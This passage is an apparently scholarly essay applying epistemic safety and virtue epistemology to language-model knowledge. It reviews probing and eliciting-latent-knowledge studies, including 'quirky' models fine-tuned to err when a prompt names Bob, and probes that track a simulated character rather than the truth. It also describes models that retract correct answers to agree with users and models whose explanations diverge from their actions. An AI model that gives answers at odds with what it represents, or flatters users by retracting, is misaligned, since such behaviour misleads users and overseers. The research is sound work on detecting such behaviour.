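Closeness depends on more than probability. People generally deny that someone can know a lottery ticket has lost by thinking about the odds, but accept that they can know it by reading the result in a newspaper, even though a misprint is more likely than a jackpot. Pritchard attributes the difference to how much would have to change for each belief to be wrong. The ticket would win if a few balls fell differently, whereas a misprint would have to get past several layers of checking.

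The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a glitch in a typesetting machine might require less change than seven balls landing in the right slots. If so, Pritchard's explanation would imply that nobody can gain knowledge from newspapers. Williamson suggests that a possibility is less close if it goes against a trend. This supports the view that Ernie knows, since his chute has a perfect record, but someone still has to decide which trends matter.

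Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, holds that safety has a different structure from probability. Suppose a model has 1,000 beliefs, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. But if each belief is true in every close situation, then in every close situation all 1,000 are true together. Williamson accepts that, in extreme cases, people can know something that is objectively improbable. This preserves the principle that we can combine pieces of knowledge, but an owner who relied on all 1,000 beliefs would still want to know about the 63% chance of at least one error.

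Critics also complain that safety is too vague to settle disputed cases. Williamson agrees that it is vague, and thinks we often have to decide whether someone knows something before we can say which situations are close enough to matter. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the structure of knowledge rather than define it, but it is little help with language models, because we are trying to find out whether they know things.

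### Claims that could not have been false

Since 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible situation, nobody could believe this falsely, so any belief in it passes Sosa's test. Sensitivity has the same problem, because there is no situation in which the claim is false. *Global Safety*, a paper on this difficulty, describes Paige, who gets the answer 156 from a broken calculator that produces numbers at random. Her belief is safe and trivially sensitive, but she does not know the product.

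The problem extends to facts that could have been different, but not easily. In another case from *Global Safety*, Fred is colour-blind and believes that the frog in front of him is green. Every frog in the area has evolved to be green, and frogs of other colours could not easily have got there. Fred's belief is therefore safe, even though he cannot tell green from red.

Case B, the lucky guess, works the same way. The village's location is fixed, so the model's belief that it lies north of the town would have been true in every close situation. Much of what people ask language models about is also fixed by the time they ask, including capitals, dates and the meanings of words. Simple safety therefore excludes very few lucky guesses about such facts.

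The usual fix is to count false beliefs in other claims too. Pritchard now requires that the believer could not easily have formed any false belief on the same basis. Paige fails this test because her calculator could easily have shown 146. Williamson counts only similar claims that the believer holds on a similar basis. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* proposes that a belief is safe if the believer could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question.

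The last proposal depends on how one states the question. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* discusses Sam, whose faulty calculator calls every number prime. Sam happens to check a prime number. He could not easily have got a false answer to "Is this number prime?", but he could easily have got a false answer to "Which numbers are prime?" by checking a different number.

A model with a faulty multiplication rule would be like Sam. Suppose that to multiply 10*a* + *b* by 10*c* + *d*, where each letter is a single digit, the model computes

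100*ac* + 10(*b* + *d*) + *bd*

The middle term should be 10(*ad* + *bc*). For 12 × 13, *a* and *c* are both 1, so the mistake makes no difference and the model gets 100 + 50 + 6 = 156. It would get the same answer however often someone asked. Neighbouring questions may reveal the fault:

- For 12 × 14, the rule gives 168, which is correct.
- For 12 × 23, it gives 256, but the correct answer is 276.

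The rule works for all 100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 19, but for only 324 (4%) of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. The model's belief about 12 × 13 is therefore safe if only products of numbers from 10 to 19 count as neighbours, and unsafe if all products of two-digit numbers do.

The wider range seems right if the model uses the rule for every two-digit product. If it used the rule only for numbers below 20, the rule would be a sound shortcut. Examining the model's computation could help show which it does, though this would not always settle the range. *Global Safety* describes a bowl in which the apples are real and the other fruits are convincing plastic copies. Sofia points at an apple and correctly believes it is one. If she believes this because it looks like an apple, she could not have been wrong, but she could easily have pointed at a plastic pear and believed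 it was real. The paper solves this by including other claims within the subject the person is inquiring into.

Pritchard's later theory also requires a belief to come from the believer's ability. Roland and Cogburn (2024) argue in *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* that this addition does not solve the problem.

### Close possibilities for a language model

To apply safety to a model, researchers have to choose which changes count as small. Rewording the question could count, and so could adding irrelevant context, such as a paragraph about football before a question about geography. Dies and colleagues note that both can change a model's factual judgements. The context must be irrelevant because a model given good evidence against its belief should revise that belief.

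Sampling is a third possibility, because a model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. For a fixed prompt, sampling doesn't affect an internal state that researchers read before the model writes anything. But if the model first writes out its reasoning, each sample gives it different text to build on. If the state then represents the right answer in seven of ten samples and a wrong one in the other three, it is unsafe, even if researchers happened to read it in one of the seven.

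The remaining candidate for a close possibility is another training run, with different random starting weights or the training text in a different order. Whether this should count is doubtful, because a model, like the raffle winner who learns from an encyclopedia, may know a fact that it could easily have missed the chance to learn. Other runs could still provide evidence about whether a model is guessing. If ten runs on the same text produced five models that placed the village to the north and five that placed it to the south, the text probably did not settle the village's location.

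In case C, the model recalls Germany's capital only in familiar wordings, and whether its belief is safe depends on which wordings count as close. Suppose the model's state is right for 19 of 20 slight variations on the familiar sentence, but for only 6 of 20 freely worded questions. If only the slight variations count as close, Pritchard could call the belief safe, provided that the one failure was not among the very closest. Sosa and Williamson would call it unsafe because of that failure. If the freely worded questions also count as close, the belief is unsafe on all three versions of safety, provided that false answers to the same question count against it.

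The 14 failures count against safety if the model represents Hamburg as the capital, because it then has a false belief. If it represents no city as the capital, it has only lost its belief, which safety permits. A model that was right 6 times and undecided 14 times could be safe but would often be unhelpful.

One way to write the safety condition for a model uses the set N(*x*) of close variants of an input *x*, and the share *e*(*x*) of those variants on which the state represents a false answer. The strict version requires *e*(*x*) = 0. This condition resembles reliability, but it is measured around one question instead of over everything users might ask, and its standard is stricter.

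Sampling a few variants cannot establish that there are no errors. If the state is right on all 20 randomly chosen variants, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take 299 variants without a mistake. On the strict version of safety, a single close error makes a belief unsafe, so it makes more sense to search for one deliberately.

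Such a search might succeed too easily. Changes too small for people to see can make an AI system describe an image completely wrongly. If every change of that size counts as close, hardly any belief a model forms from an image may be safe. It seems reasonable to ignore such images in ordinary use, because users are unlikely to come across them by accident, but it would be a mistake in the SmartVault, where the search for plans may find an action that produces one.

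### Belief stability

Safety is easy to confuse with belief stability, which is how far a model keeps a belief as the context changes. Dies and colleagues define graded stability for a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of statements *x* for which Pr(P | *x*) > *t*) / (number of statements *x*)

Here *x* ranges over the other statements in the set that the model does not reject, including those on which it suspends judgement. Pr(P | *x*) is the probability of P given *x*, and *t* is the lowest probability among the statements that the probe classifies as believed. To estimate Pr(P | *x*), the researchers gave the model sentences of the form "Given *x*, P" and applied a probe to its activations.

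The tests covered 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and used statements about city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions. In the median model, a flexible curve based only on a belief's probability predicted 46% of the variation in stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for definitions. Some of the remaining variation seems to be systematic, because the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile in different models. The statements themselves or the shared method of measurement might also explain this agreement.

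The researchers also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each statement was true, and then challenged its answer three times. After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the original answer had moved in either direction. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effects were small. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely positive in 11, and was entirely negative in one.

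The definition of γ doesn't require P to be true. If a model's training text consistently gave the wrong date for a battle, the model might believe that date in every context. Its belief would have a stability of 1 but would be false and therefore unsafe. Dies and colleagues make the same point, and warn against treating stability as a score to maximise. The model in case D could also have a very stable belief that the day is calm.

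A safe belief can also be unstable. Suppose a model correctly believes that Surat is in India, but becomes unsure of this when it considers a statement about an invented city. This lowers γ, because a shift towards "neither true nor false" counts against the belief. The belief is still safe, since the model never comes to believe anything false.

Stability scores could still help researchers test for safety. Most statements about one city should have no bearing on where another is, so a drop in support for a true claim may reveal a context where the model is easily misled. Researchers could then check whether the model adopts a false answer in that context.

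### Whether generative AI is a safe source

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, applies safety to current AI systems. Pritchard grants that they are reliable, meaning that their answers are very probably right, but argues that trusting them is not a way to gain knowledge. The paper compares them to a parachute that a sensible person would not trust, because although it opens 99% of the time, it is so badly designed that it nearly fails even when it opens.

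The argument relies on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, sometimes with invented sources. When a user points out the mistake, the model usually admits it at once. Pritchard takes this to show that the model was indifferent to the truth, rather than confused or trying to deceive. It usually gives true answers because it has learned to imitate what a knowledgeable person would write, but the same imitation can easily produce false ones. Someone who believes an answer only because such a system gave it therefore has an unsafe basis for the belief. They can still gain knowledge if they check the answer independently.

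If a model sometimes invents court cases, it doesn't follow that it could easily have been wrong about where Paris is, unless the relevant method is something as broad as "believing whatever the model says". By that standard many human sources would be unsafe too, since a newspaper may print reliable lottery results and unreliable gossip. Pritchard's conclusion is more convincing for a user who cannot tell which kinds of question a model handles well, because that user could easily have trusted a false answer in the same way.

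A quick retraction is also weak evidence of indifference. Models revise correct answers too when a user pushes back, so a retraction may reflect a tendency to agree with people rather than how the model produced the original answer.

The argument carries over only partly to a model's internal states. Pritchard denies that generative AI has beliefs, or even understands the language it produces. But he treats AI as a source to rely on, like a thermometer, and an internal state could be such a source without being a belief. It would be safe if it could not easily have represented something false.

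If a model has learned to give answers that conflict with its activations, as the "quirky" models did, its internal state may be safe even though its output is not. A direct translator could be a safer source than the model's answers. If the model has no relevant information, as in case B, its state is a guess, and reading it directly does not help. A hallucination alone does not show which case applies. Haller and colleagues' results on unusual text suggest that internal states can be fragile too, at least if the probes read them properly.

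The owner also depends on the reporter. Even if the predictor's state is safe, a probe that could easily misread it is an unsafe source.

### Safe beliefs and safe believers

Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, argues that epistemologists have been asking for the wrong kind of safety. People want to be safe from error, meaning that they would get the right answer whatever it was. They have no general interest in whether the beliefs they already hold are safely true.

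In the paper's example, a man wakes up on his wedding day and sees from his watch that it is ten to nine. The wedding starts at nine. He wants to know the time so badly that he shouts to a passer-by to check, but he does not want it to be ten to nine, either in his actual situation or in one where he is wearing different socks. Piller compares wanting truth to wanting comfortable shoes. We look for shoes that fit our feet and do not want our feet to fit a particular pair. Likewise, we want beliefs that match the world, whereas safety is about whether the world would match a given belief.

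This argument does not fully support its conclusion, because wanting one's beliefs to be safe need not mean wanting the world to agree with them. The man could make his belief safer by checking a second clock before forming it. There is also a practical reason to start from the belief. The SmartVault's owner receives the answer "yes" and cannot see the diamond, so they want to know how easily that "yes" could be wrong.

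But the owner also needs to know what the model would have reported if the diamond were gone. If the building is so secure that theft is a remote possibility, a model that always represents the diamond as still there has safe beliefs, yet it would not detect a theft.

Piller suggests two broader ways to understand being sensitive to the facts, and this model satisfies only the first. The first requires a believer to be right in all close situations, whichever answer is true in them. The model meets this requirement because there are no close situations in which the diamond is gone. The second requires an ability to tell the two possibilities apart under normal conditions, just as someone can have the ability to recognise red things even when everything around them is green. The model lacks this ability, because it would represent an empty pedestal in plain view as holding a diamond.

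## Being right for the right reason

If a model's belief that the diamond is still there is safe only because the building is secure, the model deserves no credit for the belief's safety. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that knowledge requires both an ability condition and an anti-luck condition, and that neither can replace the other.

The main example is Temp, who reads the room temperature from a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and fluctuates at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches whatever Temp reads. Temp's beliefs are always true, so they are reliable and safe. They even seem sensitive, because the room would have been at a different temperature only if the thermometer had shown a different reading, and Temp would have believed that reading. Yet Temp does not know the temperature, because the helper adjusts the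 room to match his beliefs instead of his beliefs responding to the room.

A model could end up in Temp's position. Suppose it reports a server room's temperature from a broken sensor, and the cooling system takes the reported figure as its target and reaches it almost at once. A separate measurement of the room would then agree with the model's state, although the same check would expose a jammed wind gauge. To detect the broken sensor, researchers would have to switch off the cooling and see whether the model's state still followed the room's temperature.

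### Accurate, adroit and apt

Ernest Sosa assesses beliefs the way one might assess an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but a gust blows the arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Similarly, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence.

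Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge". "Reflective knowledge" also requires competently grasping that the belief is apt. *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, which defends this distinction, acknowledges that few philosophers have adopted it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Explanations* describes Sosa's later work, in which an achievement reaches its end "sufficiently through competence". The amount of competence required matters a good deal for language models, which often rely on rough cues.

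Linda Zagzebski's account adds a motive. A person performs an act of intellectual virtue when they aim at the truth, behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, and reach the truth for that reason. It is unclear what would count as a motive in a language model. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking for separate mechanisms of recall and guessing. Researchers can test for these, though they leave out most of what Zagzebski means by virtue.

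The stable fact in case A is apt, while the lucky guess in case B is not even adroit. Case D, the jammed gauge, resembles Diana's shot, with the jam corresponding to the first gust and the calm weather to the second. Case C, narrow recall, does better by this standard than by safety. If the model learned the familiar sentence about Berlin from text that was accurate for good reasons, its answer may manifest a real competence, though only in familiar wordings.

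### Intervening and environmental luck

In Pritchard's example, Roddy looks into a field, sees something shaped like a sheep, and believes there is a sheep there. He is looking at some other object, but a real sheep is hidden behind it, so his belief is true. Philosophers call this intervening luck, because something comes between Roddy's eyesight and the truth. A driver who sees the only real barn in an area full of façades has environmental luck. Nothing interferes with the driver's eyesight, but the driver could easily have looked at a façade and been wrong.

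Philosophers broadly agree that Roddy lacks knowledge, but they disagree about the driver. Pritchard thinks the driver's belief is true because of an ability, but is unsafe and therefore not knowledge. One reply is that the driver lacks the ability to recognise barns in a place like this. Pritchard answers with the example of a pianist playing in a room surrounded by water, where the walls could give way at any moment. The pianist could easily have been underwater, but is still exercising an ordinary ability to play the piano.

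Sosa accepts that the driver's belief is apt and concludes that the driver has animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge. *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology* quotes his remark that "not all Gettier cases are created equal". *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing* (García Rodríguez, 2018) argues that the example is ambiguous about which visual ability the driver has, and that the driver has limited knowledge of the barn.

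Pritchard also describes Jenny, who gets off a train in a strange city and follows directions from the first person she asks. Most people would say that she knows the way, but her informant deserves most of the credit. A theory that requires more credit for knowledge can exclude the driver more easily but has more trouble including Jenny, and requiring less credit does the reverse. Pritchard therefore requires a safe true belief that is creditable "to a significant degree" to the believer's abilities. A language model is in Jenny's position for nearly everything it learned from text. If Jenny knows the way, we can't deny that a model knows where Berlin is just because geographers deserve most of the credit.

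The model in Case D is a counterpart to Roddy. A counterpart to the driver could be a model that reads the wind gauges at ten weather stations, nine of which are stuck at "no wind". Someone happens to ask about the tenth station, where the gauge works and the day is calm. The model reads the gauge correctly, and would have noticed a gale at that station. Sosa would presumably call its belief apt, but Pritchard would call it unsafe if the person could easily have asked about another station on a windy day. The two counterparts may differ only in their gauges.

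### Testing what an answer rests on

The part of aptness that concerns the model itself is easier to test, because researchers can alter a model's activations and see what happens. A test could go as follows:

1. Find a state that represents the claim, for instance with a probe.
2. Remove or alter the state, and check whether the correct answer disappears.
3. Make an equally large change in a random direction, in case any damage of that size would have the same effect.
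4. Find out what the state itself depends on, which could be evidence for the claim or merely a shortcut.

If a probe identifies a direction *d* of length 1 in the activations *h*, removing it and pushing along it mean replacing *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*d*)*d* and *h* + α*d*

respectively, where α sets the size of the push. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a state that predicts truth as only a candidate for such an experiment, since showing that the model uses it is a stronger claim.

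*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) shows why the random control is useful. On 116 prompts that the language model Minerva-7B answered correctly, removing the direction for the correct word eliminated the right answer in 99 cases, while removing a random direction did so in 3. The model still built the right sentence and failed only at the name. The researchers present this as a check on their method, which is sensible, because removing the direction for a word should remove the word. The result does not show why the model had chosen that word.

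Other experiments have had more mixed results. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studied yes/no questions about cause and effect. Erasing a direction disrupted the model's internal comparison of paired questions. Pushing along that direction did not flip the answers, but replacing the whole state with one from a matched question did. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), directions specific to one subject changed answers more than general truth directions did, but they had little effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. They mostly changed its confidence in answers that were already correct.

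*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* uses a further control, comparing a push's effect on the probability of correct words with its effect on the probability of random ones. Even a well-controlled result may hold only in the context where researchers obtained it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that, for one set of questions, the same push had opposite effects in an empty context and after a long conversation.

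If removing a state doesn't change the answer, the result is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A change in the answer shows that it depends on the state, but *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) points out that a state can yield the right answer "for incompatible reasons". The paper proposes testing whether the state also supports later tasks, such as comparing or verifying, because two states that give the same answer may behave differently on those tasks.

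Changing the model's activations would not reveal the jammed gauge either. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) assesses the model together with its records, sensors and checks. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support when it comes from a calibrated instrument whose errors would show up in later checks. If a model writes it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, the support is weak even if the sentence is true.

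### Recall, association and guesswork

A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to tell these two causes apart in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They counted a completion as a guess unless it appeared among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. To study shortcuts, they used invented people, whose birthplaces no model could have memorised.

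They then used causal tracing, which corrupts the model's representation of the subject, restores the original activations at one place, and measures how much of the answer's lost probability returns:

(P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(original) − P(corrupted))

The middle layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most for memorised facts, while the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesses. No single place was decisive for shortcuts. A small classifier given only these measurements could distinguish these three kinds of completion, and a fourth consisting of ordinary text that did not state a fact, with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

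These results are promising, but the shortcut examples all involved invented people, so the classifier may partly have detected unfamiliar names. Saynova and colleagues also say that their filters miss some shortcuts. Their results show that averages can mislead, too. When they mixed the three kinds of factual completion in roughly equal parts, the overall pattern looked like that for memorised facts, although two thirds of the examples were of the other two kinds.

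In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked at errors instead. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They attributed an error to a learned association if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. For instance, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. The same association would produce a correct answer if someone asked where Obama taught law.

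Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly. By this measure, 1,406 of its 8,787 errors (16%) came from associations. Such errors made up about 29% of all errors in the most popular of three groups of subjects and 1% in the least popular. The sorting method guarantees that information from the name matters for these errors. But other interventions, which altered the activations at the name and at the end of the prompt, affected these errors in much the same way as correct answers.

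With Llama, methods for detecting errors from internal states scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on the association errors, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the other errors. The second step of the test above therefore can't establish aptness on its own, because false answers can depend on the model's representation of the subject just as true ones do. Some of the 3,506 correct answers probably come from lucky associations too, though Cheang and colleagues count them all as recalled facts.

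The line between evidence and a shortcut is not sharp either. If nine in ten authors with Swedish-sounding names were born in Sweden, such a name would be fairly good evidence that an author was born there. Whether an answer based on it is apt depends on how much competence Sosa's "sufficiently" requires.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

The reasoning a model writes out can also be wrong even when its answer is right. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of reasoning by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

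*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies flaws in the reasoning behind correct mathematical answers. Some answers are right by luck, as when a solution crosses out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, or finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |*x*|. In a "miracle step", the right answer suddenly appears after confused working. When the researchers made their small model answer without any working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

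Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers. If so, a miracle step need not be luck. A student who remembers an answer from a textbook may know it without being able to derive it, and the same could be true of a model. The written working would then be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

The same problem affects the experiments in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. A language model repeatedly adjusted the settings of a compiler (the software that turns code into machine instructions) to make programs run faster, and explained each choice. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. When it tuned the training of neural networks, 60% of its changes helped and 90% of its explanations matched. The paper reports a margin of error of 10 to 15 percentage points for these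 rates.

If both compiler figures cover the same attempts, between 43% and 82% of the successes came with a wrong explanation, which is between 31% and 59% of all attempts. In one case, the model said its change would make the processor's fast memory miss fewer requests. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate hardly changed. Camilo Chacón Sartori, who wrote the paper, calls such successes epistemic luck.

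The paper's own account of the results counts against this reading. It suggests that the actions succeeded because training had given the model "genuine heuristics" about compilers, which sounds like competence. Experts also can't always explain their skill. Philosophers often discuss people who reliably sort male chicks from female ones without knowing how they do it, and their success would not become luck if they explained it wrongly. Chacón Sartori recognises this kind of tacit expertise but thinks language models are the opposite, because they explain fluently without acting on their explanations. That is a good reason to distrust the explanations, but it doesn't show what the actions are based on.

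Comparing the model's choices with random settings would help show whether it has any skill. If random changes also made programs faster about 72% of the time, the model's success would show no skill, but if they did so only 30% of the time, it would clearly show some. Researchers could then give the model false measurements and see whether its choices changed. If the choices stayed the same, they would rest on what the model had learned in training, which might still be sound.

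### Responding to the quality of evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models respond properly to different kinds of evidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, science questions with passages of evidence in the prompt, and asked how confident the models were in their answers. Coincidental evidence contained the right answer, but based on irrational reasoning, a guess or a vague memory. Conflicting evidence contained misinformation, and irrelevant evidence came from a different question.

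| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Sound | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Coincidental | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Conflicting | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Irrelevant passages lowered both confidence and accuracy, though they should have affected neither. Passages from an unrelated field did less harm. In the tests of stated confidence, GPT-4o was the only model whose confidence fell significantly when it was given conflicting evidence.

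With coincidental evidence, the models often adopted the right answer without becoming more confident. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise unreliable evidence. That seems slightly harsh for the science questions, since someone's vague memory is still some evidence and the models' confidence did not rise as it did with sound evidence. The results are worse for mathematics, where the coincidental evidence was wrong working with the right final answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 8% to 84%, and its confidence from 74% to 99%. GPT-4o was more cautious, with accuracy rising from 24% to 54% and confidence falling from 92% to 83%.

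An answer copied from flawed working in the prompt would pass a test that only checked whether the answer changed with the evidence. A better test varies the quality of the evidence but not the answer it supports. Kim and colleagues also did this, for example by attributing the same answer to an authoritative source or to an anonymous post. The models' stated confidence rose with stronger evidence, but their accuracy sometimes fell when the source was more authoritative or the passage more detailed.

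## What elicitation methods recover in experiments

Kim and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence behind a right answer. In most elicitation experiments, researchers simply apply a method to questions whose answers they already have and count how often it gets them right. The count doesn't show whether the model came by the truth in a way that amounts to knowledge.

### Searching for consistent answers

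Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what a model represents as true without relying on human labels, which may be mistaken, or on the model's output, which may imitate false text. They used the fact that a clear question cannot have both "yes" and "no" as its answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

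1. Write each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻).
2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", to remove the difference that comes merely from the last word.
3. Train a linear probe *p*, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all questions of

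   [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

4. Answer "yes" if the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) is above 0.5.

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from getting a low loss by always outputting 0.5. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so minimizing it does not identify which answers are true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions, so their evaluation used labels for that one choice.

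Averaged over five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The search's accuracy also varied about half as much between prompts as that of the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the search remained at least as accurate as before. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the prefix did not mislead most of the other models.

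These results measure reliability over ten datasets, and the prompt changes test a small part of safety. They provide little evidence about whether the correct answers were lucky. If every error came from a guess with an even chance of being right, about 40% of the correct answers would be lucky guesses.

### Features more prominent than truth

Features other than truth can also be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question mentions a city and 0 if it does not, and let the probe give *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero even though the probe's answers only show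 which questions mention cities.

The proof does not show that a search would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the feature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search.

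In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of each review. The methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice stated her view several times.

The Alice result matters more for ELK because a human simulator's answers can be just as consistent as a direct translator's. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

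Lucky guesses can also pass this test, as they can other tests of coherence. Subtracting the averages would remove the uniform lean towards "yes" in case B, but not consistent guesses that differed between villages.

A newer method looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tried it on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, as expected, because the preference was arbitrary and nothing in the model reflected it. The paper also shows that consistent labels can be wrong. On a task at which models far outperform people, the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

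Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including probes trained on easy labelled questions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. On prompts about whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

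Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method should give the maths solutions extreme scores and the value judgements middling ones, so the maths should account for nearly all the variation in scores. It accounted for less than 60% with every method that lacked labels for the task itself. If both kinds of statement contributed equally, the figure would be 50%.

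This test is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's suggestion of including claims that no model could reasonably believe, and it is one of the few that check whether a method reports confidence without grounds. However, a confident score on a value judgement might reflect a political leaning rather than a guess. In real use, nobody would have the labels needed to notice such failures.

### Models trained to make mistakes

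To test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, researchers need cases where the two differ. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 23 + 45 = 78, but not 68.

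The researchers trained probes on prompts containing "Alice", where the truth and the model's output agree, and then applied them to prompts containing "Bob". A probe that had learned to read the truth would still be right, but one that had learned to predict the output would reproduce Bob's mistakes. The measure of success is the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

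The scores measure ranking, as in Haller and colleagues' study, so 0.5 is chance. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels for Bob's prompts.

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It recovered 75% when trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its average score in that test was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Middle layers generally worked best, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead.

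These results are strong, but they cover only one change of context. The facts are the same for Alice and Bob, so the experiment tests something like Nozick's adherence condition, but not what the model would represent if the facts were different. Fine-tuning also built this change of context into the model. A probe that can ignore a name may still fail when the wording changes, or on the typos and translations that Haller and colleagues used.

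Mallen and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search can depend heavily on the prompt template. When they repeated the harder test on Mistral 7B with ten or more different templates, the share of the gap recovered by the search fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised method's share fell only from 87% to 83%. Putting the varied text inside a standard question raised the search's share to 52%.

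In at least four of the datasets, the prompt asks what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that" a certain city is a capital. The model's answer may correctly report Bob's opinion, so even if a probe recovers the right capital, the model may not have said anything false.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A yes/no question is easy to get right by chance, and harder questions need a measure that takes more answers into account. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. Let S(*q*, *a*) be a score, computed from the model, for answer *a* to question *q*. For each wording of the question,

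K(*q*) = share of pairs (right answer *a*, wrong answer *a*′) for which S(*q*, *a*) > S(*q*, *a*′)

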